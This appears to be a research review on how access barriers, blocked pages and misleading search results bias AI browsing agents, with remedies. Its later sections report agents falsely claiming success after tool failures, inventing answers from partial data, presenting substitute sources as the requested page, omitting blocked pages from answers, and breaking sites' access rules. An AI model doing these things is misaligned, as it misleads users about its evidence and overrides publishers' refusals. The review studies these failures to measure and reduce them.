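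A model that resists one kind of false page can still be misled by another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service in Chen, Ren and colleagues' tests, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of cases. Yet in Xiao and Yu's test, Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong answers 16.5 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first. This may be because promotional pages contain warning signs that a plain false statement lacks.

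The rise of 7.6 to 66 points shows what can happen when two equally plausible pages conflict and the agent reads little else. It is therefore not an estimate for ordinary searches. None of these studies measured how often a real search engine ranks a false page above a true one.

### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions that might make agents read more widely. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. They tried these instructions in a separate test with eight tool calls, in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. They did not try either instruction in the order experiment.

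| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion (points) | Change after "search for evidence against" | Change after "open a source for each answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

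Searching for contrary evidence worked better for every model that improved. It helped Luna and Sol partly because the user's suggestion had skewed their searches. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. Its searches returned at least one document supporting the right answer in about 21% of runs, compared with 76% without the suggestion. Telling a model to open a source for each answer is of limited use if its search has found sources for only one.

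Accuracy did not reliably rise with the amount of contrary evidence a model opened. GLM-5 opened contrary evidence only 1.5 points more often after the first instruction, but its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. MiniMax opened it 7.0 points more often and became less accurate. The researchers can't say why, and they describe these tests as exploratory. Before relying on an instruction, a developer would have to test it on the particular model.

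General warnings have not protected agents well. Shah and Ozgur's prompt already told agents to be sceptical and compare sources, but GPT-5 still lost 47 points. *SafeSearch* (2025) used 300 test cases with unreliable search results and concluded that reminders offered "limited protection". In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12% to 28%.

More specific instructions raised that score much further, to 67% and 64%. One said that summaries could state a wrong answer and that the agent should check them against the underlying records. The other required the agent to find at least two such records before answering. Both described the trap the researchers had set, and a user with an ordinary question wouldn't know which trap to describe.

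Checking the finished report also helped, but unevenly. Zhu and colleagues tried this with one of their research agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of its reports, depending on the model. A general instruction to verify evidence lowered the range to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked each important claim afterwards lowered it to 20–58%. With one model, using both worked less well than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

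## What agents do when the page they need is blocked

Users often give an agent a link and ask for a fact from that page. If the agent can't open it, the agent can look for the same text elsewhere, answer from a different source, or report that it failed. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models handle this in *AgentHeal*. They used 675 tasks in a sandbox of 161 artificial sites and 180 tasks built from barriers they recorded on real sites in October 2026. The agent can usually tell that something has gone wrong, whereas in many of Zhang's cases the server reported success but delivered no content.

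### Nine kinds of barrier

The tasks cover nine kinds of barrier in equal numbers.

| Cause | Barrier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The web has changed | Removed or moved page | A "not found" error |
| | Version change | A data service that has retired its old address |
| | Outdated page | A page that still opens but no longer has the data the user needs |
| The site wants a person | Human verification | A captcha |
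| | Login | A page for members only |
| The owner restricts access | Paywall | A subscription journal |
| | Bot rules | A robots.txt ban or a refusal by the server |
| | Legal restriction | A block on visitors from some countries |
| The service is down | Throttling or outage | A "too many requests" error |

Each barrier lasts for the whole task, so retrying doesn't help. A university login would open many paywalled pages, as it did in the "Spanish plume" searches, but it can't restore a deleted page.

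### Copies, versions and look-alikes

Liu, Sun and colleagues sort the pages that an agent might use instead into three kinds. A copy has the same content as the blocked page, such as a published article that its author also posted in a university repository. Another version belongs to the same work but may differ in content, such as the preprint of that article. A look-alike has a similar title, author or topic but is a different work, or comes from a source that nobody can verify.

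Suppose a user links to a journal article about a drug trial and asks what share of patients relapsed. The article is behind a paywall and reports 12%. Its preprint, written before the final analysis, reports 15%. An article with almost the same title, about a different trial of the same drug, reports 22%. The right response depends on what the agent can access.

| Best source within reach | Response that counts as a success |
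|---|---|
| A copy of the published article | 12% |
| The preprint | 15%, with a statement that this comes from the preprint and not the published article |
| Only the article about the other trial | No figure, and an explanation that a paywall blocked the article |

An agent fails if it gives 15% without mentioning the preprint, or if it gives up when it could have found the preprint. If a copy is available, an agent that uses the preprint fails even if it tells the user, although many users would be satisfied with that answer. An agent also fails if it breaks a site's access rules at any point, whatever its answer.

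In the sandbox, the blocked page and its copies share one answer, while every other version and look-alike has a different one, so the researchers could tell from an agent's answer which source it had used. They also made good sources hard to find. The general search engine mostly returned look-alikes. To find anything better, the agent had to use a web archive, a scholarly index or a similar service, and this took 4.2 steps on average.

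### Three variants of each task

The sandbox has 225 requests, each in three variants with identical wording. In the first, the page opens normally. In the second, a barrier blocks the page, but the agent can reach a copy or another version. In the third, a barrier blocks the page, and the agent can find only look-alikes or nothing related.

Because the request never changes, the agent can't tell from the wording whether an acceptable source exists. An agent that always answers fails the half of the blocked tasks that have no such source, and one that always declines fails the other half, so neither can score above 50% on them.

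An agent that never answered a blocked request, but always explained the barrier correctly and asked the user for help where needed, would score 50%. Eight of the 13 models scored below that.

### How the models did

Average success in the sandbox fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one. The table shows percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Found a copy or version when one existed | Reported honestly when none existed | Success on replayed real sites |
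|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6 | 55.8 | 48.7 | 78.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 62.8 |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1 | 27.1 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 |

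The models would have ranked very differently on a test with only working pages. MiniMax had the best score of the 13 models without barriers and the second worst with them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek scored almost the same on blocked tasks, but Haiku found few alternatives and usually reported when it had no acceptable source, while DeepSeek found nearly twice as many alternatives and reported failure less reliably.

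When no acceptable source existed, the agents reported this and named the barrier correctly in 58.0% of sandbox tasks and 61.2% of replayed ones. Failures in the other 42% of sandbox tasks included giving false answers, running out of steps, misidentifying the barrier and breaking an access rule. DeepSeek averaged more than 37 steps on these tasks, compared with fewer than ten for Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol.

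Agents did better on the replayed sites, where their average success rate was 63.4%. They found a copy or another version in 70.1% of the replayed tasks where one existed, twice the sandbox rate. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the sandbox's misleading search results and hidden alternatives, whereas searching for a real article's title sometimes finds a legitimate source. The replayed results are probably the better guide to everyday use, though the replayed tasks had no barrier-free version for comparison. Agents broke an access rule in 11.0% of sandbox tasks and 17.7% of replayed ones.

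Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models tended to do better overall, so the best current agents may well beat these averages. But more capable models were not always more honest. Qwen3.8-27B found a legitimate source four times as often as the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but reported honestly less often (54.2% compared with 61.8%).

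### How a barrier becomes a false belief

Suppose the agent in the drug-trial example searches for the blocked article's title. The first result is about the other trial, so the agent reads it and tells the user that 22% of patients relapsed. The user now believes this was the relapse rate in the trial they asked about, when the true rate was 12%. If the agent had said that it couldn't open the article, the user would have known they still needed to find the figure.

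If an agent can't open a page and presents a substitute as the page the user requested, its answer gives no sign of the lost coverage. A survey would have the same problem if an interviewer found nobody at home, questioned the neighbours and recorded their answers under the original address. The response rate would not show that the household was missed. Substitution may also bias the agent's conclusions in one direction. For example, if preprints in some field tended to report larger effects than the published articles, agents that used the preprints without saying so would overstate those effects.

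In *AgentHeal*, agents succeeded in only 31.9% of tasks on average when other versions or look-alikes competed with the best source. GPT-6.1 Sol found a legitimate source in 48.7% of the sandbox tasks where one existed, but its other scores imply that it succeeded in only about 33%. In the roughly 15% of tasks where it found a legitimate source but still failed, it must have used another version when a copy was available, or failed to tell the user that the version was different. The reported scores don't separate these two errors or show how many wrong answers came from look-alikes.

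Agents seem more likely to give a wrong answer when they receive a plausible substitute for the data they need than when they are denied access. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents that worked with files, databases and a local web server. When the system denied permission, the agents honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs and gave an invented or wrong answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave an invented or wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half of the rows in a sales table and reported the result as total revenue.

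Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually accepted incomplete data the first time they saw it. When a tool returned partial or damaged data, 91% of the agents repeated the request at most once. A look-alike page is a different problem from incomplete data, but it could mislead an agent in the same way because it shows no sign of an error.

*AgentHeal* tests this only for single documents, each with a definite answer. On a disputed question, an agent can skip a blocked article and open the next result without saying anything false about the one it skipped. Its answer will still be skewed if the blocked articles mostly favour one side. Listing the blocked articles would warn the user that evidence is missing, but wouldn't reveal which side they support. A high *AgentHeal* score therefore doesn't show that an agent can judge the balance of evidence.

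### Whether deployed tools disclose what they could not read

In tests, consumer products have sometimes replied that they couldn't access a blocked page and sometimes substituted other material. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that when asked for the text of an MIT Technology Review article, the standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity both replied that they couldn't access it because the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

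Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, used substitutes for articles from two companies that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarise a PCMag article, it used tweets about the article, syndicated versions and coverage elsewhere. For a New York Times article, it summarised reports from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. A syndicated version may be a true copy, but another newspaper's report can be accurate and still leave out the original's exclusive findings. The Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report how clearly Atlas told the user about the substitutions, and a handful of requests can't show how common they are.

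OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models are more open about failed searches. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety report, OpenAI described browsing tasks in which it had disabled the tools or made them return errors. It classed 61% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had rewarded the GPT-5 model in training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a similar test with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

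In these tests the tool doesn't work at all, which is easier to notice than one blocked page among twenty good ones. OpenAI also ran the Astra test without the instructions against deception that it uses in its products, so users may see fewer such failures.

Agents can be much less likely to disclose a failure when the user presses for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a failed tool call, such as a web page that had timed out, and collected 3,600 replies. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success. Among the three models in the main test, false claims were close to zero for neutral requests but reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. If a user insists on a yes or no about a blocked page, the agent may therefore give an answer it has no evidence for.

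An agent can also note in its reasoning that a page was blocked but leave this out of its answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an AI citation checker that classed 2.74% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable. In at least 23.9% of those cases, its reasoning mentioned refused access, a cookie wall or a page that wouldn't load. Anyone who saw only the verdict could mistake a blocked page for a doubtful citation. The true share may be higher, because the count misses barriers the checker didn't mention.

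### Written guidance for blocked agents

Agents may handle barriers badly partly because nobody has told them what to do. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. None of the prompts included instructions for when a tool fails.

In a test, Liu, Sun and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash written guidance that set out the access rules and required a structured final report. In the report, the agent had to list the sources it had used, state how each substitute related to the page the user wanted, and explain what had blocked that page. The guidance also included the instruction to "never present a different resource as the one requested".

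With this guidance, DeepSeek's success rate on blocked sandbox tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%. It found a legitimate source more often (62.7%, up from 52.0%) and reported honestly more often when there was none (82.7%, up from 68.4%). Running the same model in Claude Code, a ready-made agent program, raised its success rate only to 59.8%.

The guidance closely follows the benchmark's scoring rules, so part of the gain may come from telling the model what the graders wanted, though disclosing a substitute is useful to real users too. The researchers tested the guidance on only one model, and even with it, success on blocked tasks was 26 points lower than on unblocked tasks.

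Other experiments suggest that requiring a structured report reduces false claims more than a general request for honesty does. In a test by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, an instruction to be open about failures cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%, while requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut them to 0.8%. Sethi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write either "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, which reduced dishonest answers after a tool failure from 14.10% to 0.87%. Neither experiment included working tools, so they don't show whether the same instructions would make agents reject good pages.

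When an agent can't open a source, disclosing what it used instead doesn't make up for the missing evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate the carbon footprint of argan oil. The key paper was behind a paywall, and the agent gave up looking for energy data after one failed search. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead and disclosed this under "limitations", but it scored only 0.4 for how well its conclusion matched the correct one.

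## What the cases share, and how the bias can be measured and corrected

The eight cases provide different amounts of evidence for access bias. For each case, the table lists the material the agents lost, whether anyone showed that it differed from the rest, whether anyone showed that losing it changed the answer, and whether the agents could tell it was missing.

| Case | What the agent lost | Shown to differ? | Changed answer shown? | Could the agent tell? |
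|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues on fetch tools | Text loaded by scripts, some file formats, the ends of long pages, recent changes | No | Only as outdated facts | Seldom |
| Zhang on false success codes | The main content of up to a fifth of "successful" pages | In type of source, not in conclusions | Yes, in checks of cited sources | Often not |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues on robots.txt | More reputable sites than misinformation sites | Yes, in reliability | No | Only if it tries to open the page |
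| IPPR on the BBC | One major publisher | Not measured | No | Probably not |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues on library access | 40 of 102 articles for Codex, 64 for Claude Code | In age and publisher, not in conclusions | Not tested | It met some blocks but could not count the missing articles |
| Chen, Ma and colleagues on search methods | Indexed documents that the search ranked too low | No | Yes, in accuracy | No |
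| Shah and Ozgur on a false top result | True articles that it left unread or disbelieved | Yes, by design | Yes | Seldom |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues on blocked pages | The page the user asked for | Yes, by design | Yes | Usually, but it often failed to say so |

Only the last two cases show both a difference and a changed answer, and in both the researchers wrote most or all of the pages themselves. Nobody has yet shown all three steps in a single case on the live web. Zhang comes closest, but the verdicts changed because a model treated captchas and error pages as if they were the sources. The articles that failed to load may have agreed with the pages that opened.

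Whether an agent can tell that evidence is missing depends largely on when the filter acts. A refused download produces an error message, whereas a page outside the search index leaves no trace. Even when a model can see that its evidence is partial, it may not draw the right conclusion. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested when models declare that something does not exist. When models saw only part of the relevant collection, the right answer was "unknown". In one set of real documents, they wrongly answered "none" more often with a partial collection than with a complete list that covered too narrow a subject. The results varied by model and prompt.

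### Asking the same question with and without access

The most direct way to test the effect of an access filter is to ask the agent the same question with and without the filter. This works only if the filter can be switched off without changing anything else. The university login did not meet that condition because it removed paywalls and bot blocks together. A third run could separate the two effects by leaving the agent logged out but giving it the free articles that bot blocks had kept from it.

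Each condition also needs several runs, because answers vary by chance. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 22 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts change when an agent gains access. If 11 change to yes and 11 to no, the changes show no sign of bias in either direction. If 18 change to yes and 4 to no, the share of yes answers has risen by 14 percentage points, which chance would rarely produce.

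One run can also contaminate the next. Shah and Ozgur avoided this by removing the false article from the index after every run. Contamination is harder to prevent on the live web because several fetch tools store pages and failed requests and reuse them for a day or more. If a publisher lifted its block for the second run, the agent might still get the stored refusal from the first. Chen and colleagues found that the tools treat the same address with a different tag on the end as a different page, so adding a new tag for each run should prevent the reuse of stored results on sites that ignore such tags.

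A paired test measures the effect of one filter, not the total bias. Even with the login, Codex missed 20 of the 102 articles, and comparing its two runs gives no information about those. To estimate the total, researchers can skip the search and give a model all the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) did this for questions that agents had answered with 59.5% accuracy. Given the evidence directly, GPT-4o could have raised this to 87.5%. The 28-point gain is an upper limit on what better searching could achieve, because it also includes the effect of changing the model that read the evidence.

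### Checking against a known set of sources

Counting what an agent missed requires a list of what it should have found. A published literature review can supply one, and Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest repeating their test with reviews on other topics. The method assumes that the list is complete and that the agent can't see it. The second assumption failed once in their study, when NotebookLM, one of the tools they asked to search for the articles, used the review's public dataset despite being told not to. They had to discard that result.

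Checking results against a known set reveals losses that comparing tools with each other would miss. The five tools in the first search together found 57 of the 102 articles. At least some of the other 45 were probably missing from every list, though a few could be among the 19 articles that Gemini reported without naming. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) reported a similar result for papers that had inspired later research. About half of these target papers did not appear in any search during an agent's run. An agent's first search supplied about two thirds of the target papers it saw, and follow-up searches added few.

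Known sets can also show which kinds of papers searches miss. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that medical databases contained but searches had failed to find. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17%. These were conventional database searches, but an agent that uses the same databases could well miss the same kinds of papers.

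A test in a small collection may misjudge how an agent would do on the whole web. Chen, Ma and colleagues enlarged the BrowseComp-Plus collection from about 100,000 documents to almost 9.8 million by adding ordinary web pages. Keyword search improved slightly, while the two embedding models became worse at finding the marked evidence. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% when it used one of those embedding models. The ranking of the search methods stayed the same, so comparisons between tools seem to carry over to a larger collection better than the exact share of evidence found.

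### Logs of pages tried, read and cited

A log of an agent's searches and downloads can show at which step it lost a source. This works only if whoever runs the agent cooperates, the log is complete, and the agent's tools keep the steps separate. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes an agent with separate tools for searching, reading through the results and opening a document, so its log can distinguish documents that appeared in the results from those the agent opened. The agents in the comparison had a single search tool that returned the results directly, so their logs could show only which documents had appeared.

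*Diagnosing Search Behavior* used such records to separate wrong answers where the agent never retrieved the necessary evidence from those where it retrieved the evidence but failed to use it. Missing evidence was the more common cause for five of the six agents. The study attributes this mainly to the agents' queries rather than the search engine, which suggests that better queries would have helped these agents more than access to more of the web.

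Citations can't replace these logs. Tannenbaum expresses the chance that an answer cites a page as a product:

**chance of citation = chance that the page reaches the model × chance that the model cites it once it has**

Suppose an agent cites a newspaper in 10% of its answers. It may find the newspaper in every search but rarely choose it, or find it in only 10% of searches and cite it whenever it can. Licensing the newspaper's articles would do little in the first case but help in the second. IPPR's count of citations can't show which explanation applies to outlets that rarely appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

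Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, compared the pages that AI models read with the pages they cited in about 14,000 logged conversations. Perplexity's Sonar model visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. GPT-4o seemed to cite nearly every relevant page it visited, but the researchers attributed this to OpenAI disclosing only part of the log, which means a company can make its product look more thorough by disclosing less.

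Even a full log omits pages that no search returned. It can also record a download as a success when the tool gave the model an older copy of the page, or when the page was a captcha. Zhang therefore recommends that evaluators publish how many downloads were real content and how many were block pages, shells or other unusable pages, and judge sources only on the usable downloads.

### How evenly a search system exposes documents

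In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay proposed a measure called retrievability, which can show whether a search system neglects some documents in general, something a researcher can't tell from the log of a single question. To calculate it, a researcher sends the system many queries and counts how often each document appears near the top of the results, for instance in the first ten. A document that appears there for 120 of 1,000 queries scores 120.

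The researcher then uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to summarise how uneven the scores are. It is 0 when every document has the same score and approaches 1 when a single document in a large collection gets all the exposure. Four documents with scores of 0, 0, 2 and 8 have a Gini coefficient of 0.65.

The method requires a list of all the documents, including those that never appear, and it assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. A page on an obscure subject can score low because few queries concern it, which is one reason to compare pages within a topic, as *T-Retrievability* (2025) does. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) applies the idea to embedding models. It found that researchers can use the numbers such a model assigns to subjects to predict which ones it will retrieve poorly, before anyone runs a query.

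No study seems to have calculated retrievability for a browsing agent. The closest is *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measured how unevenly AI search services distributed their citations among websites in early 2026. The average Gini coefficient ranged from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode. These figures reflect both which websites the search returned and which of those the model cited. They also seem to exclude websites that no answer cited, in which case the true inequality is greater.

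A high coefficient is not by itself evidence of bias, because a good search engine should show a careful medical review more often than a copied blog post. To test for bias, a researcher would have to compare the scores of equally relevant pages on different sides of a question. If pages that report a drug's harms score half as high as pages that report its benefits, an agent will tend to read about the benefits.

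### Estimating what every search missed

For most questions, the full set of relevant sources is unknown. Capture-recapture estimates its size from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one tool finds 40 papers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tool found half of the first tool's papers, which suggests that it finds half of all papers. Its 30 papers should then be half of the total:

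**estimated total = papers found by A × papers found by B ÷ papers found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60**

The two lists contain 50 different papers, so about ten are missing from both.

Now suppose that 40 more papers sit behind a paywall that stops both tools. None of them is on either list, so the three numbers and the estimate of 60 stay the same. The true total is 100, and the tools have missed 50 papers instead of 10.

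The margin of error does not reflect this. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives more exact formulas, one of which gives an estimate of about 13 missing papers in this example, with a standard deviation of about seven. All of these estimates assume that every paper is equally easy to find, which is not true when some are behind a paywall.

The method works best when the two searches have different weaknesses. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, looked for clinical trials in one diabetes journal by searching Medline and by searching the journal by hand. The Medline search missed poorly indexed articles, and the hand search missed some through ordinary mistakes. They estimated that the journal contained 160 trials, with only two missing from both lists. They warn that the estimate will be too low if articles found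 by one method are also more likely to be found by the other.

Two AI tools are much more alike than a database and a person. In the "Spanish plume" search, Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. Capture-recapture would have estimated a total of at most 67 articles (42 × 40 ÷ 25), but there were actually 102.

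Researchers met the same problem when they first estimated the size of the web. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) recount in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* that Lawrence and Giles compared six search engines in 1998 and recognised their estimate as a lower bound, because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being harder to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as high. With a third source, researchers can check whether the first two depend on each other, and a review of French medical databases recommends using at least three. But a third tool blocked by the same paywall would not reveal the papers behind it.

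Paris and colleagues need only one tool because they compare repeated crawls of the same websites. If a crawler collects a random 46% of the available pages each time, then 46% of the pages in one crawl will also be in another made at the same moment. Real crawls are months apart and some pages disappear in between, so the researchers measured how the overlap shrank with time and extrapolated back to a gap of zero. For 15 crawls of German university websites, this gave a coverage of 46%. The figure refers only to pages that the crawler could in principle have collected, so it excludes locked pages.

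No published study seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate what a browsing agent missed. Tannenbaum has suitable data from four AI search products that answered the same 15 questions, but 96.4% of the cited pages appeared in only one product. The capture-recapture formula would give enormous totals for such small overlaps. Those totals would mean little because an agent answering a question stops when it has enough information and doesn't try to list every relevant page. Capture-recapture therefore suits literature searches better than ordinary questions.

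An agent might also do the calculation badly. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent told to estimate the size of a document collection by capture-recapture. In its first attempt, it named the method but instead scaled up from about 30 documents per source. After feedback, it drew 450 samples from one source and got 391 different documents, 336 of them only once. With so few repeats, the agent evidently still hadn't seen most of that source.

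### Weighting the readable sources

Weighting sources by type gave the correct figure in the four-day-week example because the agent knew how many sources of each type existed and the locked articles resembled the open ones. The usual weight for each type is one divided by the share the agent could read. Without a login, Codex found 5 of the 18 "Spanish plume" articles from before 2000, 21 of the 57 from 2000 to 2019, and 16 of the 27 later ones. Counting each article from before 2000 as 3.6 articles, each one from 2000 to 2019 as 2.7, and each later one as 1.7 would restore the original balance of ages.

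Large weights make the result depend heavily on a few articles. Claude Code found only one article from before 2000, so that article would have to represent all 18.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of source that the agent can never read. Codex found no login-free copy of any of the four articles from before 1995, so there were none to weight. Grouping them with the articles from the late 1990s makes it possible to calculate a weight, but the later articles then have to represent the 1968 paper that defined the term. If older authors used "Spanish plume" differently, the weighted result would not show it.

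Weighting also fails when sources are missing not at random. The weights depend on each source's chance of being read, and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that this chance generally can't be determined from the available data.

Reading a random sample of the locked sources solves this, because every source then has some chance of being read. If 40 articles are locked, a researcher could buy ten at random and count each as four. Ten articles leave a wide margin of error, but they provide evidence about the locked group, which reweighting the open pages cannot do.

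### Worst-case bounds

Without such a sample, an agent can still work out how wrong its answer could be. In the four-day-week example, it read 60 of 100 sources and half of them supported the claim, so the true level of support had to lie between 30% and 70%. With *m* as the unread share and *R* as the level of support among the sources read, the limits are:

**lowest = (1 − *m*) × *R***

**highest = (1 − *m*) × *R* + *m***

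The distance between the lower and upper limits always equals the unread share. For ratings on a scale, *AI-Generated Measurements* multiplies this share by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings. If 40% of one-to-five-star reviews are unread, the limits on the average rating are 1.6 stars apart. The paper also shows that no narrower range is justified without additional assumptions.

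An answer can be useful even when its bounds are wide. If 54 of the 60 readable sources support the claim, support among all 100 is between 54% and 94%, so a majority supports it whatever the locked sources contain. The agent could safely report that majority, but not if only 30 of the 60 supported the claim.

The range narrows if we assume that support among the unread sources is within 20 points of the 50% among the readable ones. Overall support is then between 42% and 58%. Readers who find that assumption too generous can substitute their own.

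The range is reliable only if the count of sources is correct. If the search index holds 80 of the 100 sources and the agent doesn't know about the other 20, it will calculate a range of 37.5% to 62.5% instead of 30% to 70%. The true figure could then fall outside a range that the agent presents as certain. For most questions nobody knows the total, so an agent should state that its range covers only the sources it found.

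Nobody seems to have applied weighting or worst-case bounds to browsing agents' answers. The bounds would be easier to try, because an agent needs only its own log to calculate them for the sources it found.

### Practical remedies

The login results suggest that better access is the most effective remedy where subscriptions are the main barrier. Users can supply their own logins, which *AgentHeal* counts as legitimate, unlike solving a captcha on the user's behalf or extracting text from behind a paywall. This creates a privacy risk, because an agent that works in the user's ordinary browser may also be able to open their email and bank accounts. A separate browser profile logged in only to the library would reduce that risk.

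Licensing agreements between news organisations and AI companies, which IPPR favours, cover users who have no subscriptions. However, deals with only a few large publishers could give an agent more evidence but a less balanced selection of it.

Using several search engines helps when each misses different pages. On the ten questions that all four products Tannenbaum studied answered, each product cited between 11.4% and 42.6% of the pages cited by the group. Ewald and colleagues likewise recommend searching at least two databases. The extra material may not improve the answer, though. In a test that Tannenbaum cites, sending several versions of a query found more relevant material, but re-ranking the results and limiting how much text the model received could cancel the benefit. Using several engines also costs more, and it doesn't help when a page blocks all of them.

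Selective rendering recovers about as much content as opening every page in a browser, in less than a third of the time. It should come before any purchase of new sources, because licensing an article is of little use if the fetch tool then loses its tables. Selective rendering can't recover pages that a site refuses to serve.

Shuffling the search results would stop one page from always having the advantage of first place. But search engines try to rank the best pages first, and a full shuffle of ten results moves the top page down nine times out of ten. It would be better to run the question twice, with the results in reverse order the second time, and tell the user if the answers differ. This doubles the computation and can't detect a false page that persuades the agent from any position, as the false documents did in Zhu and colleagues' research reports.

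Of these remedies, having the agent state what it did not read probably brings the most benefit for the effort, because it needs no new access. Medical reviewers already have a model in *PRISMA-S* (2021), a guideline for reporting literature searches clearly enough for others to repeat them. An agent could briefly report, "I found 34 articles and read 21, of which 14 support the claim. Nine were behind paywalls, three returned a robot check and one was incomplete." A reader can calculate from this that between 41% and 79% of the 34 articles support the claim.

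The statement should come from the log, not the model's memory, because models often fail to mention blocked pages. It should also name the articles so that others can check them. Written guidance that required a structured report made one model in *AgentHeal* more honest, which suggests that developers could introduce such statements quickly.

Strauss and colleagues go further and call for standard records and full disclosure of search traces. Outside researchers could then compare products, but the traces contain people's questions about their health, money and legal problems. Giving each user their own full log avoids exposing those questions to researchers, who could instead get aggregate figures, such as the share of downloads from each publisher that failed, or run their own test questions.

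### Completeness and the right to refuse

Every remedy that widens access raises the question of whether the publisher has agreed to it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person. Sites would limit the agent's request rate instead of blocking it, and the agent would pay wherever its user would have to. The case for this is strongest when someone asks an agent to summarise an article they are entitled to read.

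The comparison with a human reader is weaker when the fetch tool keeps the article and reuses it for other customers. A publisher that charges for each download is then paid once, however many answers use the copy. Publishers also lose visitors. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a link in one of Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time. If reporting stops paying for itself, agents will eventually have less of it to read, so ignoring refusals could make later answers less complete even if it makes current ones more complete.

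The proposal by Bandara and colleagues also has a privacy drawback. Each request would include the agent's identity, whom it represented and why it was asking. That would help a site distinguish a reader's assistant from a mass crawler, but a publisher could also learn who was reading about a particular illness. A token that proves the user has a subscription without naming them would serve the main purpose while revealing less.

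Agents can find more evidence without breaking access rules. On the replayed real sites in *AgentHeal*, GPT-6.1 Sol found a legitimate copy or other version in 95.5% of the tasks where one existed, and broke an access rule in 11.7% of all tasks. The corresponding figures for MiniMax-3.1-Flash were 71.6% and 42.1%. Looking in university repositories and web archives evidently works better than trying to get past the block, at least when a legitimate copy exists.

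When none does, an agent can respect the refusal and still tell the user about it. For example, it could list the relevant BBC articles by title and say that the BBC does not allow it to use them. The user could then open the articles, and the agent could include them in its worst-case bounds. Publishers would have to let search services index their titles, which costs them much less than giving away the articles and might bring them some readers.
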